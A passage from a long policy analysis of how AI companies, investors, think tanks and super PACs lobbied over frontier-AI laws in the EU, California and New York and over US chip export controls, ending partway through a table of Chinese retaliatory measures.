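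Microsoft's proposed remedies would all reduce companies' duties. In its paper, Microsoft acknowledged that a compute threshold can overlook models that perform well with little training, but it proposed nothing to cover them. The draft Code exempted a modified model from repeating the safety work if it did not outscore the original on any leading benchmark. Microsoft wanted the exemption to apply if the model had not improved in a majority of the relevant categories, so a model that had become much better at software engineering could still qualify if it had not improved elsewhere. Microsoft also asked that cloud platforms be able to leave the duties with a model's original developer, which would suit Microsoft because it sells access to other developers' models.

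France and Germany openly wanted to ease burdens on local firms. OpenAI's 2022 paper offered no measure of risk, and a Commission official who met with the company told Perrigo that it "did not tell us what good regulation should look like." Meta's published objections to the Code concerned legal certainty and scope. By signing the safety chapter, OpenAI, Google and Mistral took on commitments that Meta declined. This matters, but it shows only that they could tolerate the duties.

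A company that mainly wanted accuracy would propose a capability test that some of its own smaller models might fail. Neither OpenAI's paper nor Microsoft's contains one. The Commission could find out which companies would accept such a test by proposing a higher threshold along with compulsory capability tests for models below it.

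## How did companies fight over frontier AI laws in California and New York?

California and New York set their thresholds at $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU's. Companies argued less about that number than about what developers above it would have to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to weaken it. Much of the industry also asked Congress to override such laws, and both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

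### What the bills required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. The table compares the final texts of his bills, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), with New York's law before and after Hochul's changes.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP | Over $10^{26}$ FLOP |
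| Money test | Training run over $100m | Revenue over $500m for most duties | Compute spending over $100m | Revenue over $500m |
| Main duty | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Safety protocol, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
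| Customer checks on large clusters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and have a way to shut the model down. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. SB 53 has no such ban. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it lets the state fine them if they lie about how they manage that risk or don't follow their framework.

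SB 1047's cost test and SB 53's revenue test favour different companies. At the H100 rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, a $10^{26}$ FLOP run costs about $140 million, so SB 1047's $100 million test would have exempted hardly anyone at first. If the price fell to $1, a developer could reach about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP before spending $100 million, and the effective threshold would have kept rising as chips improved. SB 53's revenue test protects start-ups, however large their models are. A new company with a billion dollars from investors and no sales can train above the threshold and have to provide little more than a short transparency report, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The law's fines apply only to large developers. Established companies therefore carry most of the burden, which is the reverse of what Stigler would have predicted.

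That burden is light, though. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than a day's sales for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. The EU could fine the same company €15 million. SB 1047's maximum would have been at least $10 million, since the bill covered only training runs that cost more than $100 million.

### Who wanted what from SB 1047

OpenAI argued that Washington should regulate frontier models and warned that engineers might leave California. Meta, which gives away the parameters of its Llama models, objected that a developer cannot take responsibility for what others do with their copies. Google also opposed the bill. So did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies. Both investors claimed to speak for start-ups, though few start-ups could have spent $100 million on a training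 run. Their argument about indirect effects was stronger, because many start-ups build on free models and would suffer if Meta stopped releasing them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill. Some California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, which made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that "substantial problems" remained even after the August amendments.

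The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group, sponsored SB 1047, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although it would probably have covered his company xAI. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a warning from current and former employees of frontier developers, whose employers were mostly lobbying against the bill.

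Opponents won substantial changes to the bill before the final vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analysed that April's version, which also covered models trained with less compute if they were likely to perform as well as one trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024. Legislators later replaced that performance test with the $100 million test. They also dropped a proposed state agency, the threat of perjury charges, and most of the state's power to seek fines before any harm had occurred.

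### Who had the customer checks removed?

SB 1047 was unusual among state bills because it regulated data centres as well as developers. Its data-centre rules applied to anyone running a cluster capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second, the same threshold BIS chose for its own reporting proposal. These operators would have had to identify each customer that used enough compute to train a covered model, record the customer's business purpose, payment details and IP addresses, and keep the records for seven years. They would also have had to be able to promptly shut down the machines a customer was using.

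In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill without a long list of changes, including the deletion of these customer checks. It claimed that the checks duplicated "existing federal requirements". That was wrong, or at least premature, because BIS had only proposed its own know-your-customer rule by then. Anthropic also rented its computing power from Amazon and Google, which had invested in the company and would probably have had to run the checks. Anthropic gave a simpler reason in the letter, which was that the checks had little to do with how developers behave.

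Legislators still kept the checks that the bill required of cloud providers. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) listed the checks among the problems that legislators had not fixed. Newsom then vetoed the whole bill, so cloud providers avoided the state requirement a few months before they avoided the federal one. Wiener did not put the checks into SB 53, and no public document shows who decided to leave them out.

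Anthropic's other requests did better, especially the second time:

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete customer checks | No | Yes |
| Delete rules on uniform pricing of compute | Yes | Yes |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, but other bodies got some powers | Yes |
| Let developers decide what their safety protocols contain | Partly | Largely |
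| Allow 15 days for incident reports, up from 72 hours | No | Yes |
| Limit whistleblower rules to developers' own employees | No | Yes |
| Tie liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the protocol | Yes | No |

Anthropic had called the last item the core of its proposal. It wanted the state to stop prescribing safety measures but to hold a developer responsible if a poor protocol contributed to a disaster. Anthropic still told Newsom in August 2024 that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. SB 53 dropped the prescribed measures but did not include this liability, so it requires less of developers than Anthropic had offered to accept.

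### The veto message

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Newsom, 2024). He objected mainly that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted the law to consider how people used a model, such as in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument about the AI Act a year earlier.

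Companies had not been lobbying for a law that covered more models. In his veto message, Newsom also rejected OpenAI's argument for leaving regulation to the federal government, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He did not mention open models, which were Meta's chief worry, or criticise the customer checks. He came closest to the companies' position when he praised California's 32 leading AI firms and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that drives progress. The state's Chamber of Commerce made the same point when it thanked him, saying the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber (2024)).

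Newsom's complaint about size is hard to take entirely at face value. Covering small models too would have burdened the start-ups he wanted to protect, and an early version of the bill would have covered cheaper models of equal capability before critics got it narrowed. Newsom also asked for a framework that could keep pace with the technology, but SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its compute threshold every year from 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in his line-by-line reply, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. Senator Wiener's office said that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public."

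### Why SB 53 became law

Support in the legislature hardly changed between the two bills. The state Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval by 30 votes to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and approved SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The explanation for the different outcomes therefore has to include what changed for Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53.

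SB 53, which Newsom signed, does not measure risk better than the bill he vetoed in 2024. It has the same $10^{26}$ threshold, though it now counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its revenue test excludes more developers. It is also harder to update, because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. If Newsom's objection to regulating by size had been the deciding reason for his 2024 veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

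Newsom may have changed his view after reading the expert report he commissioned. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he announced the expert group on the day he vetoed SB 1047. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill and whose start-up was backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Her involvement made the group hard to dismiss as alarmist. Its June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and it found training compute a useful threshold when combined with other measures. SB 53's opening findings cite the report, and Newsom could sign the bill as the product of his own process.

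But lawmakers sided with the industry over the report's experts on outside audits. The report saw value in outside verification of developers' claims. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed a version of the bill that would have required outside audits from 2030. By September, lawmakers had removed that requirement. A later analysis by the committee attributed the late changes to "opposition concerns".

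The industry was also more divided over SB 53 than over SB 1047, though it had already been split in 2024, when Anthropic partly endorsed SB 1047 and Musk backed it. Anthropic fully endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and OpenAI did not campaign for a veto this time. OpenAI asked California to count compliance with the EU's Code of Practice or a federal agreement as compliance with state law. It got a small part of this, since developers can meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule if the state approves one. CalChamber and other trade groups still opposed the bill. Anthropic's support was firmer and OpenAI's opposition milder largely because SB 53 required what they mostly did already, so the division was as much a result of the bill's weaker duties as a separate reason it became law.

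Weaker duties are the best of the three explanations, and New York offers a check on it.

### New York's law shrinks after it passes

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its sponsors had already dropped outside audits from the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Unlike California's Governor Newsom, Governor Hochul had not commissioned an expert report. The industry lobbied her for six months, and by then it said California's SB 53 was the most regulation it could accept.

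Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, but in a memorandum she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to change it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The agreement replaced the compute-cost test with a revenue test and lowered the fines (National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026)). Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When she signed the original bill, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and asked for a federal standard.

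In both states, the governor accepted a $10^{26}$ threshold once the duties on models above it were reduced to publishing and reporting. New York did this without an expert report, which suggests that California's report wasn't essential to passing such a law, though it seems to have helped Newsom.

New York did keep some provisions that companies disliked. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, file disclosure statements every two years and pay for the office that supervises them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls some provisions "a marked departure" from California's. The most important may be the one that lets the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, consider additional reporting and publication duties. Companies that narrowed the law in the legislature will have to defend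 those changes before a regulator that is used to supervising unwilling firms.

### Preemption

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state laws by passing its own law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Developers argue that fifty sets of rules would be unworkable and that a national market needs a single standard. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz also want a national standard, as does Nvidia's Jensen Huang, although none of these state laws regulates chipmakers.

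In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Governors and attorneys general from both parties, child-safety groups, and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations had all objected. The ban was so broad that it drew the kind of organised opposition that Olson thought weakened an industry. A narrower bill on frontier developers would have upset far fewer people. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) noted that Newsom signed SB 53 after this failure, so he could present California as filling a gap.

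Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to add it to the defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, federal agencies might argue that a law like New York's interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with federal rules or violates free speech. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order unless a court agrees. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

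The complaint that companies would face fifty different sets of state rules is weaker for frontier models than for most uses of AI. Hochul's amendments brought several of New York's definitions into line with California's, so a developer can prepare much of the same material for both states. California also accepts the general case for uniform rules, since SB 53 overrides any new rules on catastrophic AI risk from the state's cities and counties. A developer could still reasonably worry that the next ten states to pass laws will adopt different requirements.

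### What AI money bought in the midterms

The industry also tried to influence who was elected to write the laws. Super PACs are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

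Two political networks got most of the attention. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national standard. Federal filings show that it received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It aimed partly to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules, as Stan (2026) described in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to counter Leading the Future.

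Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition matters less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Both networks have one arm for each party, and super PACs on both sides also spent on state races (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

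Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores (about $23 million by Sataua's figures). Bores came second in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not gain Leading the Future an ally. But the race showed other state legislators how much opposition spending they might face over a bill like RAISE.

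The table shows the networks' spending in eight contested races, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12, Democratic primary | $8.1m against Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Graham | – | Graham lost |
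| Montana 1 | $0.59m for Flint | – | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1 | $0.51m for Buckhout, in the primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
| Florida 25 | $0.26m for Moskowitz | $0.86m for Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2 | – | $0.96m for Marques, in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8 | – | $0.60m against Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.27m for Ricketts | Ricketts won |

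In these eight races, Leading the Future spent about $8.4 million on the winning side and $5.9 million on the losing side. Public First spent $0.9 million on the winning side and $16.8 million on the losing side, though it called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Bores primary accounts for most of Leading the Future's money on the winning side and most of Public First's on the losing side. Without it, neither network has a strong record. In the two races where they opposed each other, Public First spent more and lost.

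The November results are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI laws. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans, some of whom would have lost anyway. South Carolina is a partial exception. Annie Andrews used the AI money against her opponent, calling her "Data Center Darline", so the spending may have done harm there.

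Leading the Future seems to have seen the danger. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, much of it on safe seats, and had $34 million left. Sledge calculated that just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing near-certain winners can earn goodwill, but it is a poor way to frighten anyone. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, achieves its impressive win rate the same way. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

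Two other results may matter more for chip policy. Pete Ricketts, the lead Senate sponsor of the MATCH Act, kept his seat with a little support from Public First. Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the Chip Security Act in the House, lost his seat despite money from the cryptocurrency industry. If his bill drops out of the defence package, it will need a new sponsor in January.

Leading the Future has just over $20 million left to spend on preemption. Preemption will be harder to pass in a Congress run by Democrats, who have little reason to override laws that Newsom and Hochul signed unless the same bill puts federal duties on frontier developers. Trump would also have to sign that bill.

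## How do think tanks and advocacy groups compete over chip policy?

Unlike super PACs, which try to influence who gets elected, think tanks and advocacy groups try to influence lawmakers already in office. They have supplied some of the ideas and much of the evidence that Congress uses on chip policy. Most American think tanks are charities, so donations to them are tax-deductible, but the law limits how much they may lobby. A group that wants to lobby freely usually sets up a second organisation whose donors get no deduction, which is why the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) has FDD Action and the Center for AI Safety has an Action Fund.

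### Who wants tighter controls

The groups that want tighter controls agree on little else. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) worries mainly about China's armed forces, and in July 2026 it published a warning by Jack Burnham that even limited sales of high-end chips to Chinese buyers were a serious risk. The Institute for Progress usually works on speeding up science and construction. In January 2026 the Daily Caller News Foundation, a right-wing news service, cited the institute's estimate that China would not make a chip comparable to the H200 before late 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) publicised an appeal by security experts for the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

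Even the American Enterprise Institute, which normally favours free trade, has published the case for controls. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit." At the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey argued for the Chip Security Act in a May 2026 article. Heritage now lists Dorsey as a former analyst, so the article is safer to treat as one author's opinion than as Heritage's policy.

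The Center for AI Safety is best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues almost entirely from the threat of China. It quotes Senator Tom Cotton, compares selling chips to selling F-35 fighters, and describes how Chinese authorities use AI to track Uyghurs. This emphasis is sensible lobbying in a Republican Congress and needn't be insincere, but a senator could read the paper without learning that the group worries most about extinction.

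### Who wants looser ones

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which generally favours light regulation of technology, has been the most consistent opponent of new controls. Its *Allowing Nvidia’s H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) welcomed the White House's reversal on the H20. After the Nvidia scandal, *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026) warned against the OVERWATCH, Chip Security and Remote Access Security bills and asked for targeted enforcement instead. Castro argued that further American limits would help Beijing's existing effort to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. In November 2025, Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centres to use them.

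Castro also acknowledged that Chinese companies keep looking for Nvidia's best chips in overseas data centres. That weakens the argument, because it suggests they still lack good alternatives at home.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is only partly on this side. It published an objection to putting tracking mechanisms in chips, but the piece did not argue for selling more chips to China.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has published both views. Gregory Allen, who directed its AI centre, said on a CSIS podcast in August 2025 that "all the best Chinese AI companies say: buying H20s would help", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Allen also thought Huawei would be a much greater threat to Nvidia if the United States had never restricted it. That autumn, CSIS published *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* by Thomas Howell,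 a trade lawyer who advises another CSIS programme. Howell called the bill protectionism and denied that American buyers faced a shortage, a claim that looked much weaker a year later.

CSIS also hosted Jensen Huang on 3 December 2025, the day he met Trump and Republican senators, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang courts Washington amid China chip export debate* (Combs, 2025). A research institution can reasonably host people who disagree, but a lobbyist can cite either author as "CSIS", and a busy congressional aide may not check who wrote the article.

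### From a paper to a bill

Location verification is an example of a think tank idea that reached Congress. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which proposed building controls into AI chips. RAND, a much larger research organisation, published its own proposals the same month.

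The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes two of RAND's mechanisms. Under "offline licensing", a chip could do only a limited amount of processing before its owner had to renew a licence. A "fixed set" would limit which other chips a chip could communicate with, making it harder to cluster thousands of them for training.

In spring 2024, Aarne and Asher Brass wrote a narrower paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on location verification with "landmark" servers. Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan took up location verification in July 2025, and Bill Huizenga's June 2026 text refers to a "trusted landmark server".

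Congress took only the mildest part of the original idea. The licences RAND proposed could have let a government limit how much computing a buyer did, which is close to a cap. The current bill mainly helps BIS enforce existing export controls.

The order of events makes it likely that the drafters worked from these papers, but the shared vocabulary doesn't prove it. Bills have no footnotes, and network engineers had used the word "landmark" in this sense for years. Supporters could then point to prototypes on Nvidia's chips when the industry called the technology unproven.

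### Numbers, testimony and letters

The smuggling estimate that supporters of tracking cite most often also came from a think tank. In June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites the 140,000 figure without the range. The range matters because 10,000 smuggled chips would be a policing problem, while several hundred thousand would mean the controls were failing.

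Other groups collect evidence that a congressional office couldn't gather by itself. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with South-East Asian trade data and company records. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

Senate hearings put such work on the official record. On 11 June 2026, ITI's Mike Flynn spoke to the Banking Committee for the technology companies, and David Feith argued for export controls at the same hearing (Feith, 2026). Feith had overseen technology policy on Trump's National Security Council until April 2025, when Trump dismissed him and several colleagues after Laura Loomer, the activist who later attacked the OVERWATCH Act, questioned their loyalty.

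Open letters have a poor record. In July 2025, 20 people with national security backgrounds asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to block H20 sales, as *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs* recounts. The administration allowed the sales anyway and took 15% of the revenue. The letter supporting the GAIN AI Act also failed. Letters may still help sympathetic members of Congress, who can point to the signatures when colleagues question whether a bill has credible support.

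### Fellowships and jobs

A congressional office may have one aide covering technology and several other subjects. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, pays for people with technical knowledge to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow costs the office nothing and may be the only person there who can explain a FLOP threshold. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, was paying for Horizon fellows in offices writing AI policy. Both organizations said Open Philanthropy did not direct the fellows' work.

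Permanent jobs matter more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Two of its researchers, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, joined Biden's National Security Council, which helped design the October 2022 chip controls. Khan had written about the chip supply chain at CSET. Chhabra later went to Anthropic and Khan to the Institute for Progress.

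The Trump administration has recruited from other places. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, went on to the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the conservative groups that support the Chip Security Act. Officials can change rules directly instead of arguing for changes in papers, though they can lose that influence abruptly, as Feith did when he was dismissed.

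Small groups also have a chance to influence AI bills because few voters follow the wording. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) urged AI safety researchers to take part in policymaking for that reason. The post describes draft language, for a different bill, that would bar organisations from becoming licensed AI evaluators if they took money from donors linked to AI companies. Disputes over who funds whom may therefore end up in the law.

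### Who pays

A very rich donor can pay for a cause whether or not others contribute, as Olson's dominant company does for its industry. In AI safety, that donor has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

| Group | Views it has published | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
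| CNAS | Mostly for tighter controls | Open Philanthropy, technology companies, defence contractors |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | For tighter controls | Open Philanthropy funded its sister charity |
| Institute for Progress | For tighter controls | Open Philanthropy and others |
| American Compass | For tighter controls | Hewlett Foundation and others |
| FDD | For tighter controls | Publishes no full list of donors |
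| CSIS | Both | Companies, governments, defence contractors |
| ITIF | For looser controls | Technology companies, including Google, Intel and Microsoft |

In its 2025 report on global compute, CNAS thanked Open Philanthropy for its support and said it keeps sole editorial control, takes no institutional positions and does not lobby. Pentagon contractors also gave at least $6.7 million to CNAS and $4.1 million to CSIS between 2019 and 2023, according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants a less military foreign policy. Most of these contractors have little direct interest in whether Nvidia sells to China, but think tanks that treat China as a military threat may help them sell weapons.

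### Does the money buy positions?

Critics of the safety donors say that a few rich people have bought a policy network. Politico reported in late 2023 that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, helped draft Biden's AI order, which set the $10^{26}$ reporting threshold. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, September 2026) made a similar charge about organisations that warn of AI's dangers. The charge is more serious because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which would gain if fewer chips reached its Chinese competitors.

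Trump officials went further that month and attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many of its followers work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy grew out of it. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported the Pentagon's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", and critics' reply that the campaign was a distraction from public concern about AI. The campaign doesn't seem to have reduced that concern. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

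The donors bought influence, in the sense that CSET and the Horizon fellowships would have been much smaller without them. The claim that they did it for Anthropic is weaker, because Open Philanthropy gave CSET its $55 million two years before Anthropic existed, and FDD, Cotton and the China hawks in Congress had their own reasons to want chip controls.

Anthropic's donations are easier to connect to its interests. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the advocacy group linked to the Public First super PACs. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who speaks for Public First, also led ARI. The connection is relevant because Anthropic and ARI both support the chip bills, although ARI campaigned for AI regulation before Public First existed.

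ITIF's funding invites the opposite suspicion, but its positions do not simply follow its donors' wishes. Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, and ModelRepublic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* listed it among the early backers of the OVERWATCH Act, which Castro opposes. (The original bill had a fast track for trusted American companies exporting to allies, so Microsoft had something to gain, though its trade association later opposed the bill.)

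Nobody seems to have published a study that tests whether funding predicts a think tank's position on chip controls. The table shows a pattern, but donors look for groups that already agree with them, so the same pattern would appear even if funding never changed a group's position. A proper test would compare what each group published before and after a large grant. Allen and Howell reached opposite conclusions at CSIS within a few months, which is slight evidence against a simple link, although their programmes may have had different donors.

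### The split on the right

Both Republican camps say they want America to dominate AI. The president's technology advisers tend to measure dominance by sales, and Sacks's test for any export control was "What maximizes our global market share?" (quoted by CSIS). The Washington Post's *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* described a serious debate inside the administration over whether to sell China as many chips as possible. National-security conservatives such as Cotton, Jim Banks and Brian Mast care more about denying China computing power. The two camps are closer on smuggling. Krishnan acknowledged "broad and bipartisan concern" about it, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund now uses his remark to promote the Chip Security Act.

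Free-market conservatives mostly side with the advisers, though sometimes with reservations. In the R Street Institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*, Mark Dalton argued that controls give Chinese companies "an imperative" to make their own chips. The American Action Forum saw a case for easing controls but thought that taking 15% of Nvidia's revenue undermined it. The group warned that if Washington sells exemptions, policymakers may later dismiss a real security risk as another bargaining move, an argument that supporters of controls could also use.

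The two sides clashed openly on 15 January 2026, the day after Trump formally approved H200 sales, when about a dozen right-wing social media accounts began attacking the OVERWATCH Act. ModelRepublic, a newsletter from an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, found that seven of them said the bill would strip Trump of his power. Two had typed "AI" with a small L instead of a capital I, which suggests they copied from a shared text. Several posts blamed Democrats for the bill, although every sponsor was a Republican. Others claimed that it would give Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, a veto over chip policy. In fact, Trump could veto any attempt by Congress to block a sale. Sacks shared one of the posts with the comment "Correct."

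Mast, the bill's author, accused Huang of using "paid minions", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Nobody has produced direct evidence of payment. Some of the accounts had apparently taken part in earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservatives to post, but ModelRepublic conceded that the talking points might have circulated among friends. Loomer has denied taking money for posts. Nvidia did not respond to either outlet. The shared typo is good evidence of coordination but does not show who organised it. Mast's committee still approved the bill almost unanimously six days after the posts began.

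Both sides kept seeking conservative support. In May an opinion article in The Washington Times praised Trump for taking Huang to Beijing and criticised think tanks for fighting "a rearguard action" to keep the controls. In July Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

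Build American AI, a nonprofit on the other side of the regulation debate, did pay influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to WIRED reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The nonprofit has ties to a political fund backed by technology executives. Its message could easily help the chip hawks, since voters who come to fear Chinese AI will probably oppose selling China the chips to build it.

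The hawks have done better in Congress, where Republicans vote on China in public, while the advisers have done better at the White House, which controls the licences. The scandal strengthened the hawks. Cotton called it "just the tip of the iceberg", and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported in late November that a bill might attract enough votes to override a veto. Republicans will lose their committee chairs in January, but Democrats will still need the hawks' votes to override a Trump veto.

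## How does Chinese retaliation change what chipmakers and governments want?

China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets and used to be one of Nvidia's largest markets. Since 2023, Beijing has used both as leverage against US chip controls. American companies that lose Chinese customers have more reason to lobby against the controls, or at least to avoid being seen supporting them. A mineral shortage instead puts pressure on the White House, which can relieve that pressure by dropping a control.

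### What Beijing has done since 2023

| Date | Step before it | Beijing's measure | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | US chip controls of October 2022 | Ban on Micron's memory in critical infrastructure | Over $3bn of Micron's yearly sales at risk |
| July 2023 | Dutch limits on ASML's DUV machines | Export licences for gallium and germanium | Delays and higher prices |
| August 2024 | No single US step | Export licences for antimony | Price more than tripled in 2024 |
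| December 2024 | US limits on fast memory; 140 Chinese companies blacklisted | Ban on selling all three to the US; antitrust case against Nvidia | About $3.4bn of US output for gallium and germanium |
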